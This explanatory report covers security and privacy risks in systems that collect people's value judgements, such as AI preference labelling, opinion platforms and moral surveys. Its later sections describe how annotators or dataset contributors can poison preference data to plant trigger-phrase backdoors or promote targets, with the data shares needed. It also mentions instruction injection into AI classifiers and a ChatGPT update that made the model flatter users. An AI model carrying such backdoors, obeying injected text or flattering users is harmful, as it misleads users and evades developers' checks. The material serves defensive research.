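# Security of systems that collect personal value judgements: attacks and defences

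## Systems that collect value judgements, and where they can be attacked

Many organisations ask large numbers of people what they consider good, bad, better or worse, and keep the answers. AI developers do this to train and test chatbots, public bodies to consult citizens, and psychologists to study morality. The resulting records are *value data*, meaning labels, ratings, votes, survey answers and free text in which a person makes a value judgement. A *participant* is anyone whose judgements a system collects, whether a paid annotator, a survey respondent, an interviewee or an ordinary chatbot user. The *collector* is the organisation that runs the system and holds the data.

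Value data need the three standard properties of information security. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data, and whatever the collector computes from them, change only in ways the collector has authorised. Availability means that the system works when participants and the collector need it. An attacker may therefore try to read or change the data, or block the system. The usual idea of integrity fits value data poorly, since an answer can reach the database unaltered and still be false because the participant lied or does not exist.

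### Five kinds of system

In paid annotation, a developer hires people to compare answers written by AI models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public example, Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Meta used a labelling platform to hire 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators chose the best of four candidate answers 233,319 times and explained 44% of their choices in their own words. They also wrote the prompts after the opening turn of each conversation. The researchers built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which required a record of those traits. Other collectors ask for more personal information. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, a paid research platform, to judge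 28 models, and sorted them by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, down to the individual British party.

Companies that supply annotators also keep records of the work itself. Mercor, which provides expert contractors, uses a third-party tool called Insightful to log working time, take several screenshots an hour and process activity signals. Mercor also verifies identity. Personal files become visible if the worker opens them while the timer is running. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* states that its contractor platform may record the full screen during a task and use the device's camera to collect facial geometry and eye-tracking data. This monitoring is used to show that a real, attentive person did the work, but the resulting records can reveal far more about an annotator than the labels do.

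However, the labels can reveal more about a person's values than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues also had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, who each chose among answers to 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as travel recommendations or help with writing. For each request, the researchers had selected three model-generated answers: two that leaned opposite ways on a contrast such as secular against traditional values, and a balanced one. By averaging a participant's choices, they could place that person on a scale from secular to traditional without asking about religion.

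Chatbot users supply unpaid value data when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added these clicks as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering its users, and it withdrew the update within days. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that users' clicks can affect how a widely used model behaves. The clicks also expose personal information. According to Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its chatbot Claude clicks either button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it, but anything the user typed about their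 own life remains in the text.

Opinion-voting tools collect judgements on statements that participants write. The best known is Polis, in which people vote to agree, disagree or pass. *Export*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, lists what an operator can download: every vote with its time, the text of every comment, and the opinion group that a clustering algorithm assigned to each participant. The data use numbers instead of names, and the operator can add an identifier from another system. Such data are *pseudonymised*, meaning that further information can still link the numbers to people. A participant's comments and votes carry the same number, so anyone who links that number to a person learns both what they wrote and how they voted.

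Sitra, Finland's innovation fund, promises anonymity in its Polis surveys. According to its *Privacy Policy Concerning the Polis Service*, it nevertheless collects each participant's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to stop anyone from taking a survey twice on the same device. It keeps the addresses for a month. Sitra states that it cannot directly link an address to a participant, but an internet provider often can. The check against repeat voting therefore creates a record that could help identify participants, which an anonymous survey would not otherwise need.

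Moral surveys ask people directly about their values, and researchers increasingly combine them with annotation. For *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), 57 students, activists and AI researchers judged YouTube comments about disgraced celebrities. They also completed a 30-item moral questionnaire, which scores from 0 to 5 how much weight a person gives to each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and volunteered their gender, age, nationality, ethnicity, education and employment. Annotated moral corpora focus on the texts. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of conduct prompted by 104,000 everyday situations, and labelled them for moral judgement, legality and cultural pressure. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 Reddit comments with moral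 labels from five trained annotators. The researchers also hold the annotators' sexual orientation, household income, religion, politics and moral questionnaire scores, which they share only on request. European law gives special protection to several of these items.

Moral questions have no answer key, and honest people often answer them differently. Lo and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.50 on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, but only 0.22 on whether the comment was acceptable. A collector who discards unusual answers as suspect will therefore discard sincere minority views along with false answers.

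The newest kind of system is the AI-run interview. Anthropic (2025) tested its Anthropic Interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworker platforms. Researchers and the model plan the questions, the model interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes and adapts its follow-up questions to the replies, and researchers then use AI tools to find themes in the transcripts. Participants also completed a survey about their work. They agreed to publication of the transcripts, which have since become a test case for re-identification, the linking of a record without a name to the person it came from. Soon afterwards, Anthropic opened the interviews to Claude users generally. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. Their replies discuss illness, bereavement and life under shelling as well as AI. Under the terms for sessions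 from 23 March 2026, Anthropic keeps account data, timestamps and session identifiers with the answers, and may analyse one person's interviews from several studies together.

### From judgements to a trained model

Suppose a collector asks 10,000 people 50 yes-or-no moral questions each, and has each person write a paragraph of reasons. One question is whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life. In this example, 7,000 participants answer yes, and the collector wants a chatbot to reflect this. For each question, the collector has a model write two answers, one defending yes (A) and one defending no (B). Each judgement then becomes a *preference pair*, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one the participant preferred. The survey yields 500,000 labels.

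A *reward model* is a model trained on preference pairs to score answers as the participants would. Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, set out the standard method, which relies on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

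Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With 7,000 labels for A and 3,000 for B, the best fit is a lead of ln(7,000/3,000), or about 0.85. One false label moves this lead by roughly 0.0005. This calculation considers one question alone, but a real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so false labels on one question can also shift the scores on others.

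In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Scores can also come from sources other than the reward model. OpenAI, for example, combines several signals, and their relative weights affect the result.

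*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of r(A), the formula takes

β × ln(probability of A under the model in training / probability of A under the starting model),

and likewise for B, where β is a constant that governs how far the model may move. Training thus raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. From a security point of view, RLHF creates one more thing to protect, since the reward model is a compact record of the participants' collective judgement that somebody could copy or alter.

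With either method, the chatbot can learn only from differences between the answers that participants saw. Zhang and colleagues trained two language models towards particular values, using DPO and other methods. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, most leaned the same way, and training hardly changed the models. When the researchers instead instructed a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Whoever chooses the candidates can therefore considerably influence the outcome without changing any labels.

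### One judgement through six stages

One participant's yes to assisted dying passes through several stages, starting with recruitment, when a platform invites her, checks who she is and notes that she fills a place for women over 55. She answers on a web page, and her reply is stored in a database under a code. Analysts count it, place her in an opinion group and run an AI classifier over her paragraph. The collector releases a report and perhaps a file of answers without names. Finally, her judgement becomes a preference pair used to train an AI model. The table lists what an attacker could do at each stage.

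| Stage | Read | Change | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Names, payment details, traits used for quotas | Who gets in: invented people, or too many from one group | Invitations to a group, or sign-ups from a region |
| Answering | Replies in transit, IP address, timing, screen recordings | The wording of a question, the candidate answers, the reply itself | The survey site, by flooding it with traffic |
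| Storage | All answers, and the key that links codes to names | Individual answers, or the code attached to them | The database, by deleting it or encrypting it for ransom |
| Analysis | Derived traits such as opinion group or moral profile | Weights, filters, the output of AI classifiers | The computation, with entries that make it fail |
| Release | Everything in the published file, permanently | Copies that other people download | Publication, by legal threat or pressure |
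| Training | Signs in the model's behaviour that a given record was in its data | Labels, the reward model, the chatbot | A training run, or use of the finished model |

Storage holds more of the data in one place than any other part of the system. At one bit per answer, the 500,000 judgements fit into 62,500 bytes, less than a typical photograph, and the 10,000 paragraphs add a few megabytes. An employee could email out the whole survey as an attachment, and a limit on large transfers would not catch it.

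Ray Chowdhury and colleagues warn that an attack at any step from labelling to training may expose the people who gave the labels. Their protection covers only the label, and they treat the prompt as public because it usually comes from an existing dataset. That assumption is reasonable for the survey's 50 fixed questions, but not for Community Alignment, where annotators wrote most of the prompts, or for a thumbs-up stored with its whole conversation. The protection also doesn't cover the paragraph in which a participant gives their reasons.

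Free text also exposes the analysis stage to attack. Anthropic used classifiers built on Claude to sort its 80,508 interviews by what people wanted and feared. Any classifier like this can follow instructions contained in the text it processes, so a participant can write an answer meant to steer it.

An ordinary security rule can also block people from contributing judgements. Since 17 July 2026, Mercor has refused sign-ins through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, with no individual exceptions. The rule makes it harder to disguise a location or run several accounts, but it also excludes anyone who can reach the site only through a VPN. If these people are concentrated in certain countries, their judgements will be systematically missing from the data.

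### Attackers by access

A participant can attack the system without breaking into it, because she sees the questions and any candidate answers and controls her own replies. In the survey of 10,000, one dishonest person can move the result on a question by at most 0.01 percentage points. Real systems vary widely in how much weight they give one person. Annotators for Community Alignment made about 65 comparisons each on average. For HH (helpful and harmless), an older public dataset that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, 115 people made 169,352 comparisons, or nearly 1,500 each. Trager and colleagues' five annotators labelled more than 9,600 comments each on average, and two of them could decide the label of a comment that three had read. To become one of those annotators, an infiltrator would have had to complete two months of training and be selected from 27 candidates.

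An outsider starts with no account or contract and has to use published files, models the collector releases, or weaknesses in the collector's website and its staff's passwords. In an open Polis conversation, there is little distinction between outsiders and participants, because anyone with the link can join in a minute.

The collector's employees can often read and change data with the access their job requires. Anthropic limits its interview records to workers with a need to know. Such a rule reduces the number of possible attackers, but the analysts who need the records still have access. Employees can also tamper with stages that participants never see, for example by changing a filter or reversing the labels in a training file.

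Suppliers include the labelling platform, the polling company, the maker of the monitoring software and the host of the database. Each may hold its own copy of some records, protected by security that the collector does not run. Suppliers can also pass copies on. According to an October 2025 version of Mercor's *Privacy Policy*, the company could send workers' interview recordings, transcripts and résumés to outside providers of language models, and it gave the companies hiring through it access to résumés, interviews and salary expectations. A supplier that serves several collectors is also a more valuable target than any one of those collectors. Outside researchers and journalists who receive interview data, as Anthropic allows, also hold copies beyond the collector's direct control.

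A state can take any of these roles by hacking, placing an employee or enrolling participants, and it can also use the law. Anthropic lists its duty to cooperate with authorities among its reasons for processing interview data. Encryption that stops a thief gives little protection against a court order if the collector holds the key. A state can also block access to a survey at the network level. Where participants expect officials to read their answers, some will give the answers they think officials want, which falsifies the data even if nobody has tampered with the system.

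## Why data about a person's values are sensitive

There are three arguments for protecting people's moral judgements more strictly than a shop protects product ratings. The first is that value data reveal traits that the law protects, such as religion and politics. The second is that a person whose values leak cannot replace them like a stolen bank card. The third is that other people can use the data to harm that person or influence what they think. There is strong evidence that answers on contested questions reveal political leanings, and that employers and governments have punished people for their views. The evidence that a profile of someone's values helps an AI system persuade them is much weaker.

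### Predicting traits from answers

In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) measured how well machine learning can guess an American's group from their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll. They used 83 questions on subjects such as abortion, policing and public spending, and tested the guesses on people whose answers were not used in training. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives their results for 2016.

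| Groups to tell apart | Correct guesses from all topics | Most revealing single topic |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 81.0% | Marriage, sex and abortion (75.2%) |
| High and low incomes | 76.8% | Life and trust (67.6%) |
| White and non-white people | 75.4% | Law enforcement (70.3%) |
| More and less educated people | 72.0% | Life and trust (64.2%) |
| Men and women | 69.2% | Marriage, sex and abortion (61.4%) |

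The researchers removed the questions about party and voting when they predicted ideology. Even so, accuracy rose from 68.5% in 1976 to 81.0% in 2016.

An attacker would probably be less accurate, because the researchers left out political moderates and compared only the top and bottom quarters of the income range. Many of the poll's questions also went to only two-thirds of respondents, and the researchers filled the gaps using the answers of each person's own group, which may have made the groups easier to tell apart. Rare traits are even harder to identify. Suppose 500 of 10,000 participants belong to a small religious minority, and a classifier correctly labels 81% of members and 81% of non-members. It will flag 405 members and 1,805 non-members, so fewer than one in five of those flagged will belong to the minority.

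Ordinary commercial data can reveal as much about a person as their social attitudes can. From the products and brands people used, Bertrand and Kamenica's method predicted race correctly about 87% of the time in 2016 and gender almost perfectly, but ideology only a little over 70% of the time. The datasets differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that social attitudes are unusually revealing about politics, though not about race or gender.

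The sensitivity of the data also depends on which questions are asked. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports 22 questions on which liberals and conservatives barely differed. When the researchers split the respondents at random into two halves and ranked the questions by the size of the political gap in each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.35.

Annotation data have so far given weaker predictions than national polls. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had each rated 20 online texts for toxicity and answered a short survey about the sites they used and whether they considered toxic comments a problem. A model predicted gender from the survey answers with 63% accuracy, compared with 52% for always naming the more common gender. For political stance it scored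 48% against 40%. For race it scored 47%, but the paper's comparison figure of 9% looks implausible, because it would require at least a dozen racial categories, none of them large. For LGBT status the model scored 38%, far below the 81% for always naming the majority.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used the same dataset to predict annotators' ratings from information about them. Adding demographic details and survey answers cut the average prediction error by 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Traits and judgements are therefore related, although inferring a trait from a handful of ratings is a different task.

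Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules of conduct from the Social Chemistry corpus, and found that the annotations were only weakly linked to the workers' gender and politics. This is partly because many of the labels did not state the workers' own values. Workers recorded the moral judgement that a rule already contained and estimated how many people would agree with it. The researchers also inferred each worker's politics from the voting record of their home state, which would weaken any measured link.

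Some systems ask users directly about their political and religious views. One example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. According to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), the experiment's data include survey answers from 463,675 users, who could place themselves on scales from conservative to progressive and from non-religious to religious. Anyone who obtained those records could read these views directly, without using a classifier to infer them.

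### A hard case: two answers about euthanasia

Suppose an annotator sees two chatbot answers about euthanasia, one sympathetic and one opposed, and prefers the sympathetic one. In the survey of 10,000 described earlier, such a label would disclose her belief, because the collector derived it from her direct answer to a moral question. In ordinary annotation, she may have preferred that answer just because it was clearer, or she may have been following instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the researchers' judgements from those who provide evidence or exercise authority in their own right. When an annotator applies a developer's guideline, her label reveals little about her.

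A person may not have a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for annotators who had scored nearly the same material twice. On a 100-point scale, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in one dataset and 240 of 673 in another. One annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time.

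One label is therefore weak evidence of a belief, but several together can be strong. Assume that supporters of euthanasia choose the sympathetic answer 65% of the time and opponents 35%, and that an observer starts with no idea which she is. After one sympathetic choice, the probability that she is a supporter is 65%. After five in a row it is

0.65⁵ / (0.65⁵ + 0.35⁵) ≈ 96%.

This calculation treats the five choices as independent. If the sympathetic answers were all better written, the true figure would be lower. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over many choices to place people on a scale from secular to traditional. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, cite the exposure of private beliefs as a reason to protect preference data, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) warns that an annotator's repeated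 behaviour may reflect ideology. Neither paper tests how often such inferences are correct. A written explanation can remove the doubt at once, for instance if she adds that she watched her father die slowly and wants the choice he never had.

### What the law protects

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or certain kinds of research. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. They do not include gender, age or income.

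The EU Court of Justice interprets "reveal" in Article 9 of the GDPR broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. The Court held that Article 9 covers a partner's name because it can indirectly disclose sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

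None of these cases concerned preference labels, but their reasoning suggests that the euthanasia label could fall under Article 9 even though the inference from it is uncertain. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends, because shopping habits also give clues to ideology, and a rule that covered every such clue would make nearly all personal data special-category data. A collector that asks about euthanasia, abortion or religion has little reason to treat the answers as outside Article 9 because of this uncertainty.

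Article 9 applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant asked to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that personal data include opinions and assessments, and that an examiner's comments can relate to both the candidate and the examiner. By the same logic, an annotator's rating of a named person's post may be personal data about both people.

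*EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, involved data closer to the answers in an opinion survey. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. The Board could still identify the commenters, so it had to tell them when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive them. A collector that keeps the key linking its codes to names has the same duty to disclose possible recipients.

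The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would add a version of this relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would also let AI developers keep some special-category data that remain in training sets despite efforts to remove them. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it went further than the Court had. The European Parliament and the Council of member states must agree to the changes before they become law.

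The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. California's privacy act treats ethnic origin and religious or philosophical beliefs as sensitive but does not list political opinions. It gives people a right to limit the use of sensitive data, whereas the GDPR bans its use by default. The act applies mainly to larger businesses, so it usually does not cover a moral survey run by a university or a charity.

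### Whether a leak is permanent

People cannot replace their convictions about God or abortion after a leak the way a bank can replace a leaked card number. However, many recorded opinions were never convictions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research from 1964 in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. A leaked survey may therefore contain many answers that its participants would no longer give.

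Others may act on an old record of a person's values without asking whether it is still true. In 2008 Brendan Eich gave $1,000 to the campaign for Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California, and state disclosure rules made the donation public. Eich became chief executive of the software company Mozilla in March 2014 and resigned within two weeks, after protests about the donation. Whether or not the protests were justified, the case shows that a record of a moral position can affect someone's career years later.

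A leaked record of a person's values cannot be withdrawn, which matters because someone may have a reason to use it years later. This permanence is not unique to value data, since people also cannot change their date of birth or withdraw a leaked film rating.

### Using personal information to persuade

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes, against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

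Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than those who debated a human without that access. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the increase was 21.9%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two GPT-4 conditions was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). The same information did not measurably help human debaters. On the topics where opinions were strongest, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans was not statistically significant.

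*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The data used for personalisation were closer to value data. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial attitude on a 100-point scale and their written explanation of it. Other versions trained models on such records and nine demographic and political details. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.29.

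The larger study deserves more weight in estimating the average effect. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, and small experiments that narrowly reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects. They also assigned participants a side to argue, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation. The comparison suggests that a propagandist would gain more from a better prompt than from stolen survey answers.

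But neither study gave the model a measured moral profile. Teeny and Matz, cited in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), argue that personality traits or moral foundations should work better than demographics, which many people do not consider important to who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues found that moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction, but they did not measure those values with a moral questionnaire. Errors in a profile can also make a message less persuasive. In two donation experiments, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals beat generic ones only once, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worst.

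Value data could also help a campaign choose whom to contact, such as people who are undecided or easily frightened, but these experiments did not test that use.

### Discrimination, coercion and state pressure

Disclosure can cause harm even without persuasive AI. In 2003 and 2004, millions of Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. A legislator who supported Chávez published the signatories' names, which let anyone link a single yes-or-no judgement to a named person. The economists Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez later matched the lists to household survey records and found that, after the release, identified opponents' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

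Criminals can use intimate records for blackmail. In 2020 an extortionist who had the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients and threatened to publish their notes. Therapy notes are more intimate than most data about people's values, but long interviews conducted by AI can contain similar material.

States can also obtain answers that participants gave in confidence. For the Belfast Project at Boston College, former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland recorded interviews on the understanding that each tape would stay sealed until the interviewee died. In 2011 the US government, acting for the British authorities, began to subpoena the recordings, and American courts ordered the college to hand over some of them. Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell partly on the basis of a tape. A court in Belfast ruled the tape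 inadmissible in 2019, and Bell was acquitted more than five years after he was charged.

A government can weaken even a legal guarantee of confidentiality after it has collected people's answers. American law promised confidentiality to people who answered the 1940 census, but Congress weakened that protection in 1942. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

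## False judgements that reach the training data

*Poisoning* means adding false or deliberately chosen entries to data to change what a model learns. Value data are hard to defend against poisoning because a false moral judgement looks the same as a sincere one.

Suppose four people in the survey of 10,000 choose B, the answer opposing assisted dying. One sincerely opposes it. Another clicked without reading. The third would allow it in rare cases, but she expects other participants to want much looser rules, so she chooses B to pull the result towards her own view. The fourth has no opinion and was paid to make the chatbot oppose it. The database holds four identical labels, which come from honest disagreement, carelessness, strategic exaggeration and poisoning. The third and fourth participants both misreport on purpose, but the third wants the chatbot to reflect her own values, which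 the collector did ask about.

Careless labelling errors do less damage than the same number of labels changed by an attacker. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 labels on this question favour A and 3,000 favour B. If 1,000 labels are then flipped at random, about 700 change from A to B and 300 from B to A. That leaves 6,600 for A and 3,400 for B, and the reward model's lead for A falls from 0.85 to 0.66. An attacker who changes 1,000 A labels to B cuts the lead to 0.41, and one who changes 2,001 reverses it. Random errors could reverse it only if more than half of all labels were wrong.

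Those 2,001 labels are 20% of the labels on one question but only 0.4% of the survey's 500,000. A small share of a dataset can therefore decide the result on a single topic, so the percentages in poisoning experiments mean little unless the reader knows what the attacker was trying to change.

### How a false label moves a model

Training adjusts a reward model slightly for each comparison, and the adjustment is larger when the label is further from the model's prediction. If the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred to B, an honest label for A raises A's lead by 0.3 units, while a false label for B lowers it by 0.7. Swapping the label therefore changes the adjustment by one unit, whatever probability the model predicted.

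In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a version of this for DPO. They assume a simple model that describes each answer by a list of features and learns one weight per feature. Swapping a label then shifts training by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two answers' features, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the shift before training starts. The shift also affects other questions whose answers differ in the same features.

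In RLHF, the error must then pass from the reward model to the chatbot, and it may not. Reinforcement learning strengthens only answers that the chatbot already writes occasionally. An annotator can't choose those answers, and the reward model scores them without her input. A poisoned reward model may therefore overrate a kind of answer that the chatbot never writes.

### Annotators who plant a backdoor

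A *backdoor* is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen phrase is present. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a secret phrase and then marks the more harmful of two replies as better. They simulated this attack by altering comparisons in the harmlessness part of the HH dataset, and trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

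Before poisoning, the smaller reward model agreed with the human label on 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the phrase. After the researchers altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, agreement on prompts with the phrase fell to 42.5%. With 4% of the data altered, agreement on these prompts fell to about 30%, so the reward model chose the harmful reply in roughly 70% of cases. Agreement on prompts without the phrase stayed at about 74%, so a collector who tested the model only on those prompts would not have noticed the attack.

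The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. For both model sizes, the backdoor survived all of RLHF only when about 5% of the comparisons were false. Three percent was enough if training ran twice over the prompts, or if the attacker targeted a single subject such as murder. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree, but they did not test this.

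If 100 annotators do equal amounts of work, 0.5% of the labels is half of one person's output, and 5% is the output of five people. Real pools can be easier to corrupt. Five per cent of the HH harmlessness data is about 2,100 comparisons. The average HH annotator made nearly 1,500 across the whole dataset, so two average annotators who worked only on harmlessness could have supplied that many false labels.

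The attack also depends on one person both writing the prompt and rating the replies, as HH annotators did. Rando and Tramèr note that a collector could give these jobs to different people, though they did not test it. Suppose five of 100 annotators collude, and the collector sends each prompt to another annotator at random. The five still write 5% of the prompts, but a fellow colluder rates only 4 in 99 of these, or 0.2% of all comparisons. Honest annotators rate the rest of the colluders' prompts, which gives the reward model many examples in which the phrase is present and the harmless reply is preferred. This defence cannot protect a thumbs-up button, because the user who writes the prompt also rates the answer.

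Overlapping ratings offer similar protection. If three randomly chosen annotators rate each pair and the majority decides, the five colluders hold a majority on about 0.6% of pairs. The collector pays for three times as many ratings, and the calculation assumes that honest annotators agree. They may well agree that instructions for murder are harmful, but Lo and colleagues found that they often disagree on moral questions, so a majority rule would discard sincere minority views as well as false labels. The collector can avoid this by keeping all three labels. The colluders then still supply 5% of the data, but there are usually honest labels on the same pair.

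### Poisoned pairs in shared datasets

Developers often download preference data that other people collected, which lets an attacker add complete records, including the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack meant to make a chatbot praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They used a language model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target in the intended tone, then added pairs in which the rewritten answers were marked as better.

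The researchers added 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of HH, equal to 4.6% of its size, and 3,500 pairs, or 1%, to a collection of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes. With HH, the reward model went from preferring the planted answer to the original winner in 22% of cases on average to preferring it in 88%. With the Reddit data, the share rose from 65% to 90%. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change. The researchers then had the chatbot write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the highest-scoring one. In most of their experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the chatbot wrote what the attacker wanted.

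The attack needed no secret phrase, so the change would reach every user. But it requires more control than an annotator usually has, since annotators choose between answers that someone else supplies. An earlier attack, RankPoison, only swapped the labels on selected pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that it made the reward model favour longer answers, and the chatbot then wrote longer ones.

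Baumgärtner and colleagues found that searching for the planted records did not work as a defence, because they closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. Using separate data for the reward model and the chatbot weakened the attack but did not stop it. In their main experiments, the planted answers were in both sets of data, so the chatbot had already learned to write them before the reward model began to favour them.

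Models differ greatly in how easily poisoned data affects them. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 3% of the pairs were poisoned to make them mention a company or political subject after a trigger phrase. Averaged over four such subjects, the phrase raised the frequency of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by about 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others, so a developer can't assume that a larger model is safer.

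The damage also grew faster than the amount of poison. Each percentage point added to the poisoned share multiplied the frequency of mentions by roughly the same factor. In another test, the trigger was a date. Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with the earlier dates that accompanied clean training records, and 27 with the dates that accompanied poisoned ones. It scored 28 with a later date that appeared in no training record, so a filter that removed only the known triggers would have missed that date.

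### Poison at several stages of training

Before preference training, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate example answers. Different suppliers may provide the examples and the preference pairs. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered both kinds of data to see whether the effects combine. Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Changing 90 of these (2%) made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Training afterwards on clean preference data, with either DPO or RLHF, reduced this rate to almost zero.

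The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, complied with harmful requests after DPO when the phrase was present.

| Refusal examples altered | Preference pairs altered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages together and conclude that splitting a fixed budget between stages works better than spending it all on one. But the percentages are of datasets that differ greatly in size. Half a per cent of the refusal examples is about 22 records, whereas 1% of the HH harmlessness data is over 400. The more useful finding is that altering about two dozen examples at an early stage can halve the number of false preference labels needed later.

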